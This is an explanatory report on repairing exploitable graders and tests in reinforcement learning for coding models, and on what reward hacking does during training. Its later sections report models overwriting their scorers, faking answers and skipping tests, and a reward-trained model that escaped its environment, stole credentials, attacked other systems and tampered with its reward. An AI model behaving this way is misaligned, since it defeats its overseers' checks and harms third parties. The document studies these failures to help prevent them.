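A critic that finds a real flaw in a grader usually also proposes a fix, most often a new test. A developer can check that test by running it on programs already known to be right or wrong, without training a model.

### Two conditions for a correct repair

A fix to a grader is correct if right answers still pass and the wrong answer that exposed the flaw now fails. Rajan applies this rule to individual tests. A test "truly blocks" an exploit if the reference solution passes the test and the exploit fails it. A task counts as repaired when every known exploit has at least one test that truly blocks it.

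Take the Django task about writing years with four digits, where the only test requires "0001" for the year 1. An exploit that always returns "0001" passes. A critic might propose any of these tests to stop it:

| New test | Correct solution | Exploit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 20 gives "0020" | Passes | Fails | Correct repair |
| Year 1 gives four characters | Passes | Passes | The hole stays open |
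| Year 20 gives "00020" | Fails | Fails | A false accept becomes a false reject |

The third test stops the exploit, so a developer who checks only that half of the definition would accept it. But the test also prevents any correct program from earning the reward. The partial fix from the earlier example, which puts three zeros before any year, passes both the old test and the new one, so training would push the policy towards a wrong program.

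*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) recommends using collections of programs to measure both the share of permitted solutions that the tests reject and the share of faulty solutions that they catch. Both measures are needed because a suite that rejects every program would score perfectly on the second.

### Asking a judge whether the repair worked

Rajan tried to repair 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks that had middling scores on a measure of task quality. Eight of them were hackable. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests meant to fail on a particular exploit, and a judge from the same model family voted three times on whether each test would block it. Rajan ran this loop once with the judge alone and three times with a gate that runs each new test on the reference solution. If the solution fails the test, the gate discards the test and the model writes another.

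In the main run with the gate, the model wrote 111 tests. Six gave no clear result, and 65 of the other 105 (61.9%) failed on the reference solution. If any of those 65 tests were part of a reward, the known correct fix would not be rewarded.

One bad test from the run without the gate was for Django's "escape" function, which makes text safe for a web page by replacing characters such as quotation marks with codes. The test instead required the function to turn the codes back into characters. The judge had ruled that this test blocks the exploit. Another test created a record in one database, renamed it in a second database where it didn't exist, and required the renaming to succeed. Both tests look reasonable to someone who doesn't know the code well, and both fail on the correct fix.

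Rajan then ran the judged tests from all four runs on the reference solution and on the exploit. For 61 of the verdicts that a test blocks its exploit, running the test could show whether the verdict was correct.

| Runs | "Blocks" verdicts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Judge behind the gate | 42 | 26 | 16 |
| All | 61 | 31 | 30 |

The gate helps, but the judge was still wrong on 38% of the tests that passed it. Those tests should already pass on the reference solution, so most of the remaining mistakes are probably tests that the exploit also passes. A developer can avoid these mistakes by running each test on the exploit, which is already on file.

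Errors on single tests add up over a whole task. In the run without the gate, the judge marked seven of the eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. The average quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.570 to 0.816 in that run and reached 0.797 in the main run, which used the gate. Choosing between the two methods by this score would therefore have favored the worse one.

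### How the paper's own result changed

The first version of Rajan's paper contained the mistake that the later versions describe. Its first run used the judge alone and upgraded 10 of the 11 tasks. Rajan then ran eight of the tests and found that only one was valid, six were faulty and one was an edge case. Rajan added the gate, repeated the run and reported repairing 9 of the 11 tasks.

But the gate checked only half of the definition, and the judge still decided whether a test stopped the exploit. The loop also retried with new tests when earlier ones failed. Rajan estimated that without these retries, 3 of the 11 tasks would have been upgraded instead of 9. Retrying until a judge approves can produce better tests, but it also gives the judge more chances to approve a bad one.

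Version 2 ran the tests on the exploits and withdrew the claim of nine repairs. Some of those repairs were impossible because, for at least two of the 11 tasks, the "exploit" was a copy of the correct fix, and any test that passes on the reference solution also passes on a copy of it.

Rajan also found two faults in the pipeline that had affected the version 1 repair runs without raising an error. The paper now recommends that a pipeline stop with an error when it can't apply a patch, and count a check that crashes or doesn't run as a failure. Otherwise, if a pipeline silently fails to apply an exploit's changes, the new test runs on the original, unrepaired program and fails, so the exploit appears to be blocked.

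### Repairs chosen by execution

Version 3 reports much better repairs. By then Rajan had confirmed 324 wrong fixes among the rewarded solutions in SWE-smith's training data. For 290 of them (90%), a model wrote a test that, when Rajan ran it, passed on the reference solution and failed on the wrong fix. The same procedure had worked for 55 of the 60 wrong fixes in an earlier batch, and none of the tests written for the other five met both conditions.

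This result is consistent with the 61.9% failure rate, because a model that often writes bad tests can still be useful if a program discards the bad ones and the model can try again. The two figures come from different tasks and models, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much execution checks improved the method.

The 290 tests have two remaining weaknesses. Models decided which fixes were wrong, and the only correct answer each test had to accept was the reference solution. Rajan's work on DeepSWE, the benchmark with longer tasks, shows why the second weakness matters. New tests for eight tasks rejected all 12 solutions that the review had confirmed as wrong. When Rajan ran the new tests on all 437 passing solutions to those tasks, they rejected 19 more that nobody had reviewed. Those 19 may also be wrong, or they may be correct solutions that the new tests wrongly reject.

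### Is this a problem with one family of models?

Rajan's experiment is small. Its 105 tests come from 11 tasks, so they amount to far fewer than 105 independent trials, and models from one family did the attacking, wrote the tests and judged the results. Only one of seven claimed repairs was confirmed, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 58%. Sonnet 4 is also an old model now.

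Larger studies support the finding that models often write tests that reject correct code. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write test suites for short Python exercises from a description alone, then ran the suites on 1,560 correct solutions and 904 wrong ones. Suites by four Qwen2.5 models accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 did little better without step-by-step reasoning, at 36% and 44%. On a smaller set of exercises, reasoning raised Opus's acceptance rate from 49% to 79% but didn't help GPT-5.1.

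The suites caught at least 94% of the wrong solutions, but that measure alone makes them look better than they were. When a test was faulty, the model had usually chosen an input that could expose bugs but miscalculated what a correct program should return for it.

This suggests that the model should pick the test inputs and the reference solution should supply the expected outputs. When Chen and colleagues replaced each wrong expected value with the one the reference solution returned, the number of usable suites grew by a factor of 3.3 to 10.6, depending on the model. The corrected suites still caught at least 94% of the wrong solutions. Asking the models to repair their own suites didn't work. Most of the suites that remained broken required an error on inputs that the description never mentions, which correcting expected values can't fix.

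*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on full software projects. Coding agents wrote test suites for 619 tasks, and the researchers ran each suite on an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Recognizes the reference solution | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No mistakes on a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
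| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3 | 88.6 | 50.2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1 | 83.7 | 62.2 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2 | 85.9 | 66.8 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1 | 80.2 | 40.6 | 6.0 |

On 367 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's test suite failed on the original faulty program and passed once the reference fix was applied. Only 57 of those suites also classified every other patch correctly, though this is a demanding standard because a single error among more than 130 patches fails it. More worryingly, the model's suites rejected half of the correct patches.

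One of its tests covered a setting in the web server Caddy that lists network addresses. The reference solution passed, but the test required an error when the list was empty, which the task doesn't specify. The test therefore rejected a correct patch that handled an empty list differently.

These percentages don't carry over to repairs, because the agents were writing whole test suites, while a repair writer has a specific exploit to block and can often consult the reference solution. Lu and colleagues also counted a patch as correct if it passed the official tests, which can themselves be wrong. But the study shows that tests written by several companies' current models can accept the reference solution and still reject many other correct ones.

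There is much less outside evidence about Rajan's other result, the judge's precision. Another judge might do far better than 31 out of 61. But a developer can settle the question by running both programs, and so has little reason to rely on any judge's verdict here.

### Loops of attack and repair

A grader that has been repaired once may also have other holes that an attacker could find. To address this, Zhong and colleagues used three agents in a loop. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the grader to block it, and a solver checks that honest work still passes. The hacker then attacks the repaired grader.

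The experiment on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, used the reference solution in place of the solver to save time. On the task examined, the success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62% to 0%. But the repairs also blocked `load_inline`, the standard way to submit such a program and the one shown in the task's instructions. The reference solution kept passing because it doesn't use `load_inline`, but by the eighth round the grader rejected every honest solution in the test set.

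The fixer found and repaired the problem in one later round, but then copied the faulty defence back from other tasks. Zhong and colleagues finally showed the fixer the failed honest solutions and had it relax two defences. The grader then accepted 98% of honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same share as originally, and the known exploits still failed.

A real solver reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the loop with a solver cut successful attacks by a stronger model from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task about debugging a statistical model, a new test compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. The test stopped a hack but also rejected honest solutions that legitimately changed the formula.

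### Weak-to-strong hardening

Zeng and colleagues developed the loop further in October 2026. They call the method weak-to-strong hardening because a weaker model repairs graders that have to withstand stronger ones. Their audit of 1,860 tasks was a separate study that showed the need for repairs. The main hardening experiment used 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, could solve and for which the researchers had known good solutions. It works as follows:

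1. A program moves the grader into a separate environment and passes it only the files that the task is supposed to produce, so the agent can't tamper with the grader directly.
2. The attacker, which can read the grader's code, gets up to three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task. A judge sorts real exploits from honest solutions.
3. The fixer changes the grader, the agent's environment or the list of files passed between them.
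4. The change has to clear three checks. A reviewer model looks for weakened or altered requirements, a program reruns all the stored good solutions, and a new solver attempts the task without seeing the grader or a reference solution.
5. If a check fails, the fixer gets the reason and tries again. If all three succeed, the attacker starts on the new version, for up to 15 rounds.

Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the repairs, then attacked and honestly attempted each version three times per task.

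| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed with the grader's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| After separation only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After the full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| After the loop without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

About two-thirds of the fall in the attack success rate, from 69.9% to 12.1%, came from separating the grader, before any model made repairs. The loop helped more against attackers who could read the code, but they still succeeded in most attempts. The 12.1% is an average over single attempts, and at least one of three attacks worked on 17.6% of the tasks.

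Without the three checks, the repaired graders look safer if judged only by the attack figures, but they reject about a fifth of the honest work that the original graders would have accepted. Dropping any one check did much less damage, with 87.6% to 93.5% of honest attempts still passing, so the checks seem to overlap. In an image-classification task, a repair passed all 11 stored solutions. The new solver then wrote an honest program that needed an extra file, which the repair had removed from the permitted list. The fixer put that file back and kept its other changes.

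One task from the astronomy library Astropy shows why the loop repeats. The attacker replaced a standard comparison function with one that does nothing. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, but the attacker overwrote that too, so the fixer built the comparison into each test. The attacker then invented answers for the tested cases, skipped tests and ended the run early, and the fixer had to block each of these. When the researchers instead collected up to 15 successful attacks per task and made one checked repair, attackers that could read the code still succeeded 83.3% of the time.

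The loop cost about $1.45 per task in recorded model use. The results depend on the judgment of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which decided which successful attacks were real exploits. Honest attempts counted as passing if they earned the reward, with no further check that they were correct. Zeng and colleagues also didn't train a policy on the repaired tasks, so the effect on training is unknown.

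### When no reference solution exists

A correct fix makes the grader reject the exploit and still accept right answers. A developer can always test the first requirement by running the repaired grader on the exploit, which takes no reference solution. The second is harder to test because the developer has to get at least one right answer.

When a model bases a test on the project's existing code, that code may contain the fault the test should catch. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), models wrote tests for programs with planted faults. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty program and failed on the correct one. In one case, the fault reversed a check in the scientific library SciPy so that an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test required that error.

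Several independent solutions are better than one unverified program. When programs by different people or models agree on the output for an input, a developer can treat that output as the provisional expected value and have a person check the inputs where they disagree. But *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) warns that programs that agree may share a defect, and models often make the same mistakes. Honest attempts by a fresh solver, as in Zeng and colleagues' loop, have the same limit, because someone still has to decide whether they are right.

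Sometimes a developer can test a property that every right answer must have, without knowing the answer itself. For years from 1 to 9999, a correct output in the Django task has four characters, and reading it as a number gives back the original year. These two conditions reject both the program that always returns "0001" and the one that always adds three zeros. The conditions come from the task's instructions, so if the instructions are wrong, the conditions may be wrong too. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, makes the general point that a test result is no more trustworthy than the source it rests on, whether that is a specification, an existing program or a model's opinion.

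*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method that repairs graders during training without reference solutions and keeps only the fixes that pass a validation check. It reports that policies trained this way matched the coding accuracy of a method with privileged information. This result is encouraging, but good average accuracy doesn't establish that each repair was correct.

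If nobody can test a repair on a set of known programs, an expert has to review it. *LLM-Based Test Generation* suggests recording which requirement each test comes from, what behaviour it expects, what it leaves out and where reviewers disagree. Some decisions need an expert even when a reference solution exists. Rajan found and fixed four loose scientific graders, but left a fifth alone because a specialist had to decide how large an error to allow from the method.

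Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the grader. Zhong and colleagues describe one in which the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. Inside the test environment, the result looks exactly like an ordinary deletion. The developer has to rebuild the environment so that the difference is visible, or drop the task.

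## What does training do with a flaw that nobody caught?

If a flaw gets past every critic and execution check, the harm it does in training depends a great deal on whether the grader errs at random or makes the same mistake every time.

In the Django task discussed earlier, a single test requires "0001" for the year 1. If 40% of a policy's attempts are right, 12% are the partial fix that puts three zeros before any year, and 48% fail in some other way, the test accepts every right attempt and every partial fix. Its false accept rate is then 12/60, or 20%. A grader with thorough tests but a fault that makes it accept any wrong attempt with a probability of 20% would have the same error rates, and both graders would give an average reward of 0.52. The table shows the average reward for each kind of attempt, with its distance from 0.52 in brackets.

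| Attempt | Weak test | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 (+0.48) | 1 (+0.48) |
| Partial fix | 1 (+0.48) | 0.2 (−0.32) |
| Other wrong attempts | 0 (−0.52) | 0.2 (−0.32) |

Training makes attempts that score above the average more common. If scoring errors are random, a wrong program sometimes scores well, but over many attempts it scores lower on average than a correct one and becomes less common. But if a weak test gives a partial fix the same score as a correct solution, training reinforces both equally, and more training on that test won't favor the correct one.

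### Random errors mostly cost time

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe training under random errors with one equation. If p is the share of wrong attempts, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the signal strength from the first section (the true accept rate minus the false accept rate). Everything else on the right is positive, so the outcome depends on the sign of J. When J is positive, wrong attempts die out. When J is zero, the policy drifts. When J is negative, training drives accuracy towards zero. This happens, for example, with a grader that accepts 40% of right attempts and 50% of wrong ones, which gives J = −0.1.

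As long as J is positive, its size affects only how fast the policy learns. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct attempts, and the share of wrong attempts it accepts rises from 10% to 50%. J falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and late in training the policy needs about twice as long to reach the same accuracy. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks and saw the predicted switch from learning to unlearning at J = 0.

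Real training runs end, though, so slower learning can lower the final accuracy. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the models in these experiments scored 20.8 when the checker made no errors. At J = 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error a policy can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Each time an exercise came up, they made a new random draw and, with a fixed probability, reversed every test result for that group of attempts. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of the learning signal without changing its size, so with a 20% chance of reversal the signal keeps an average of 0.8 − 0.2, or 60%, of its strength.

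Later papers cite work by Plesner and colleagues as showing that training tolerates an error rate of about 15%. In the team's current results, the average score stayed within one percentage point of error-free training at every error rate tested up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40%. The team warns against treating any of these figures as a general threshold, because they used only 90 test problems and the uncertainty range at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points.

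The pattern of errors mattered even here. Reversing 10% of groups lowered the model's best score by 0.9 points, while reversing 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.6. The policy learns by comparing attempts with their neighbours, and scattered reversals change which ones look better.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges that predicted whether a program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. It looks like the policy was exploiting the judge, but each judge had only one training run and the researchers didn't identify an exploit.

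### The same mistake every time

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of uncorrected errors by planting them in a perfect grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Some errors were random, and others depended on a property of the answer, such as whether it contained the word "python". The table gives the percentage of new sums that each of the two models solved after training. Before training, both solved about 20%.

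| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

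Graders that consistently rejected some correct answers did little lasting damage because the models learned to avoid the rejections. When one grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo fooled the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

Persistent false accepts were much worse. A grader that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. All attempts at a sum then got the same reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from and stopped improving.

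The two trigger words led to different results because the models earned each reward differently. They earned the reward for "Certainly" by putting the word in front of mostly sound working, but for "python" they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference as a phrase's "conditional advantage", the average amount by which the perfect grader scores answers containing the phrase above other answers to the same question. They then did one training run with each of 51 three-word phrases as the trigger. Four of these phrases show the pattern.

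| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Sums solved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding a common phrase that tends to appear in wrong answers destroyed the model's ability. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt. A rarer phrase that also tends to appear in wrong answers faded before the model learned to use it.

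The grader's overall error rate doesn't predict what training does with a flaw. Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that accepts near misses so that it accepted them only on one side of the right answer. The changed grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policies ended up worse, probably because it pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low. How reliably the flaw is rewarded also matters. When "python" earned the undeserved reward only half the time, the policy no longer exploited it.

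Longer training with the same grader can't be relied on to fix such a flaw. In the runs that had stalled, using the perfect grader at every tenth step recovered most of the lost progress. Preventing the collapse with "python" required using it at every second step, and the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

Wrong answers in the key are also a persistent error, but a policy can't exploit them with one habit that works on every problem. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced correct answers in the key with a model's own wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports an average loss across five mathematics tests of 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and 9.8 points when all of it was. The loss grows steadily, with no sudden collapse.

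### Which reward errors matter?

The theory in Shang and colleagues' paper helps explain why some wrong rewards do so little. In the simplest version of their model, training pushes each answer up or down in proportion to

(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

If the average reward is 0.4 and a worthless answer receives 0.3 by mistake, the second factor is −0.1, so training still makes the answer rarer. If it receives 0.7 instead, the factor is +0.3, and the answer becomes more common until the average reaches 0.7. Shang and colleagues use this reasoning to sort reward errors by their effect on training.

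| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer gets too much reward, but less than the average at the start | Benign |
| The policy almost never gives the wrongly scored answer | Benign, for a limited time |
| A middling answer gets too little reward | Can speed learning up |
| A bad answer gets a middling reward | Can slow learning down |
| A bad answer gets a top reward | Can lead to reward hacking |

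The second row fits a case in which Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a model that had already learned to follow instructions and never wrote the word. That model trained as if the grader had no flaw. The third row follows from the first section's result that a policy can get stuck on middling answers.

In the theorem behind the second row, the highest starting probability of an exploit that still counts as safe shrinks exponentially with the length of training. An exploit that a critic can reasonably ignore in a short run may therefore matter in a long one.

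The theory covers only one question at a time and a simple kind of policy, so it can't be used to predict whether a bad habit from one task will spread to others. Shang and colleagues used it to design measures of reward model quality that give more weight to harmful errors. These measures usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

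### Training on real weak tests

Egashira and colleagues designed their flaws, while Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied flaws already in MBPP, a widely used set of tests. MBPP has about three tests per exercise, and a later project, MBPP+, added about 105 more. Zhang trained two groups of models on the same 250 exercises, with the same settings and random seeds, rewarding one group using the original tests and the other using the added ones. The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with five runs of 400 steps in each group.

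Before training, Zhang chose the main comparison and set a lead of 1.5 percentage points as the limit for a harmless result. On 292 exercises that the models had not trained on, the group with the thorough tests finished 0.20 points ahead. The 95% upper bound on that lead was 0.75 points, well within the limit.

However, training added only about two points on these exercises, and a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of that gain. The result rules out a large absolute loss, but a smaller one could still matter relative to the gain.

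The group with the weak tests received 8.37 points more training reward, with no matching gain in ability.

An audit that takes little compute could have located most of the problem before training. Zhang drew 16 attempts per exercise from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the added ones. The ranking of exercises by this share closely matched their ranking by how often wrong answers earned reward during training, with a correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). On exercises that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the rewards for wrong answers.

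Failing an added test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because some added tests are faulty. Zhang therefore used written rules to classify all 2,821 rewards given to programs that failed an added test, and found that 47.57% went to incorrect code (uncertainty range 36.4% to 60.5%). The rest involved problems such as tests that rejected correct code, invalid inputs and time limits. The share was 68.84% under the first version of the rules, and fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests.

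Two other small models gave similar results.

| Model | Correlation with the audit | Gap between flagged and other exercises | Payments for truly wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 47.57% |
| DeepSeek, 1.3 billion | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45.37% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 62.78% |

Zhang checked the Llama figure least thoroughly, so it isn't good evidence that this model suffered most.

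### Why the wrong programs did not take over

In the main experiment, the share of rewarded attempts that failed the added tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, even though training kept rewarding wrong code and could have made it more common. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models would have made anyway, and that training did not teach them new ones.

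In 11.9% of the groups where at least one attempt passed the original tests, every passing attempt failed the added ones, so training reinforced only suspect programs in those groups. But each hole in the tests rewards a particular mistake on a particular exercise. Writing "python" worked on every sum, whereas the partial fix for years doesn't help with an exercise on sorting. On the exercise that rewarded wrong code most persistently, Zhang confirmed 55 wrong programs, and no two were the same. This makes it hard for a policy to settle on one habit that earns reward, so *Checking the Checkers* classifies the errors in this experiment as ones the policy can't exploit.

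Zhang then trained the DeepSeek and Llama models afresh for 800 steps and again found no growth. The evidence is fairly strong for DeepSeek, but for Llama the test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

It is less clear whether the weak tests hurt performance on exercises like the leaky ones. On the 47 unseen MBPP exercises that the audit flagged, the Qwen models trained with thorough tests scored 1.60 points higher than those trained with weak tests, while the DeepSeek models trained with thorough tests scored 1.39 points lower. Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, and the two results conflict, so neither is strong evidence on its own.

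These results come from small models, short exercises and short training runs. They cover only programming skill, since Zhang didn't test how the models behaved in other situations.

### When a policy learns to cheat

The Anthropic paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reports much more serious effects. Models learned to cheat on programming tasks that Anthropic uses in its own training, then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models to misbehave in those other situations.

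The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, gave four models programming tasks with three known ways to pass without solving the problem. The models learned about these exploits in one of two ways:

- **From the prompt.** The instructions described the exploits and asked the model not to use them.
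- **From documents.** Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described the exploits. The prompt didn't mention them.

With the prompt, all four models learned to cheat in most runs. With documents alone, both OLMo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The researchers then tested the models for misbehaviour elsewhere. In the document runs where OLMo models cheated, the overall misbehaviour score ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from a single test, "Frame Colleague", where the rate reached 65% in one run.

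Golechha and colleagues conclude that models cheated consistently, but that the wider misalignment that followed was inconsistent. The larger OLMo model trained on documents misbehaved clearly more than a comparison model whose tasks had no exploits. The increase was less certain for the smaller one, because its comparison model had also started to misbehave a little. Training on the documents raised the misbehaviour scores of two models before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't explain all of their misbehaviour. In runs that combined documents and prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model cheated, but its misbehaviour score was lower than before.

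Anthropic has since tried this on a much larger scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be exploitable. They consider the result a plausible example of what ordinary training could produce if a developer made no serious effort to find and prevent reward hacking.

In simulated security exercises, this model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made unauthorized attacks. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. It appeared well behaved when a test had no obvious grader or no way to earn reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no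 evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

### Why both findings can hold

Zhang's models were rewarded for wrong programs without measurably losing ability, while Anthropic's models learned to attack computer systems. Both results are credible because the two groups of models were rewarded for different things.

Zhang's wrong programs look like honest attempts to solve the exercise, with mistakes that the tests don't catch. The exploits in the other experiments defeat the scoring itself, and a policy can use the same trick on many tasks. Training can then reinforce a general approach of satisfying the grader by whatever means works. Zhang suggests that this sense of cheating may be what carries over into other behaviour, but notes that the leaky-test experiment couldn't check this.

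Access to the grader also makes a large difference. In *Checking the Checkers*, a small model called Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that scored it. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Another policy was scored by a language model that accepted a bare opening phrase, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

A small amount of cheating in a model's earlier training data can also lead some models to cheat during reinforcement learning. In another experiment from the same survey, six models first learned from recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

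The experiments also differ in scale. An Opus-class model trained across 80 environments has far more chance to discover an exploit, and far more ability to use it, than a 1.5-billion-parameter model writing short functions. Nobody has yet run Zhang's comparison on an Opus-class model, so ordinary weak tests might do more harm at that scale.

For a developer with limited time, this suggests looking first for flaws that a policy could exploit in the same way on many tasks, especially flaws that let it alter the scoring. A few hundred unrelated flaws, each in a different test suite, also inflate the reward and need repair, but they seem less likely to change how the model behaves elsewhere.

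### Finding out afterwards

In Zhang's experiment, a second set of tests exposed the problem. The training reward could not have done so, because it was higher in the group with the flaw. Attempts made during training also revealed holes in 74 exercises that had looked clean in Zhang's earlier audit, which used only 16 attempts per exercise.

Misbehaviour that spreads beyond the training tasks is harder to notice. Qi, Wright and colleagues say that ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign that anything was wrong with their model. The problem showed up in simulations where the model could raise its score in a forbidden way. The researchers based the simulations on real incidents reported by the UK AI Security Institute, Hugging Face and OpenAI, and they tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to such incidents.

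After investigating cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic similarly acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It could not identify a single root cause. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the rules, so a model can only report failure or break the rules.

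## How can one wrong verdict spread through repeated rounds, and what stops it?

Developers rarely review a reward only once. They repair it, train on it, look at the results and review it again, often with the same critic. A wrong verdict can then affect later rounds in four ways:

- **Missed flaw.** The critic clears a flawed reward, and a policy trains on it.
- **Needless rewrite.** The critic raises a false alarm about a sound reward, and the rewrite breaks it.
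- **False repair.** A repair fails, but the critic marks the flaw as fixed and nobody looks at it again.
- **Inherited error.** The grader accepts wrong answers, a new model trains on them, and that model becomes the next critic.

Researchers have observed parts of all four, mostly in separate experiments.

### Missed flaws, needless rewrites and false repairs

In the training runs on leaky MBPP tests, wrong code kept earning reward. But no critic had approved those tests, so the runs show only part of how a missed flaw spreads.

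*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) covers a judge that approves harmful changes inside a loop. An agent repeatedly edited a web page to raise its conversion rate (the share of visitors who take the intended action). When the agent judged its own edits, it accepted every change that made the page worse. A separate, stricter judge accepted 40% of them and rejected 37.5% of the real improvements, though these percentages come from only a few rounds. The judge could measure the page's length but had no information about how length affects visitors. A more capable judge with the same information would have the same problem.

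*Triage-PiEvo* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that collect scientific findings. In 96 tests with corrupted evaluators or hidden artefacts, agents without a separate check stored every planted false finding. A staged check kept them all out, but the paper attributes that perfect score to the check's fixed rules and the artificial tests.

The best evidence of needless rewrites is the repeated false alarms on Wang and colleagues' simulated runners, but a fixed rule raised those alarms, not a language model critic.

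Repeated rewriting can also do harm without any false alarm. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models rewrote instructions for agents up to 30 times with no feedback, and some content disappeared. Whether a detail survived depended on whether the model would have included it when writing the instructions by itself. If the same happens with rewards, rewriting could remove an unusual penalty that the task needs.

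Rajan observed false repairs directly, but their effect on later rounds is inferred. A task labeled "repaired" may drop out of review, or the label may sway the next reviewer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) makes the second possibility plausible because it found that judges able to investigate a case still changed right verdicts to wrong ones after seeing a cue. The two Claude judges in the study usually went wrong by trusting the cue too much rather than by searching too little.

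A fresh reviewer may not object to a bad repair either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that gave code 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive, even though the code silently discarded every error.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

In self-rewarding training, one model writes answers and judges them, so nobody has to supply correct answers. Some researchers report that this improves performance. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested the method on a model that is usually wrong.

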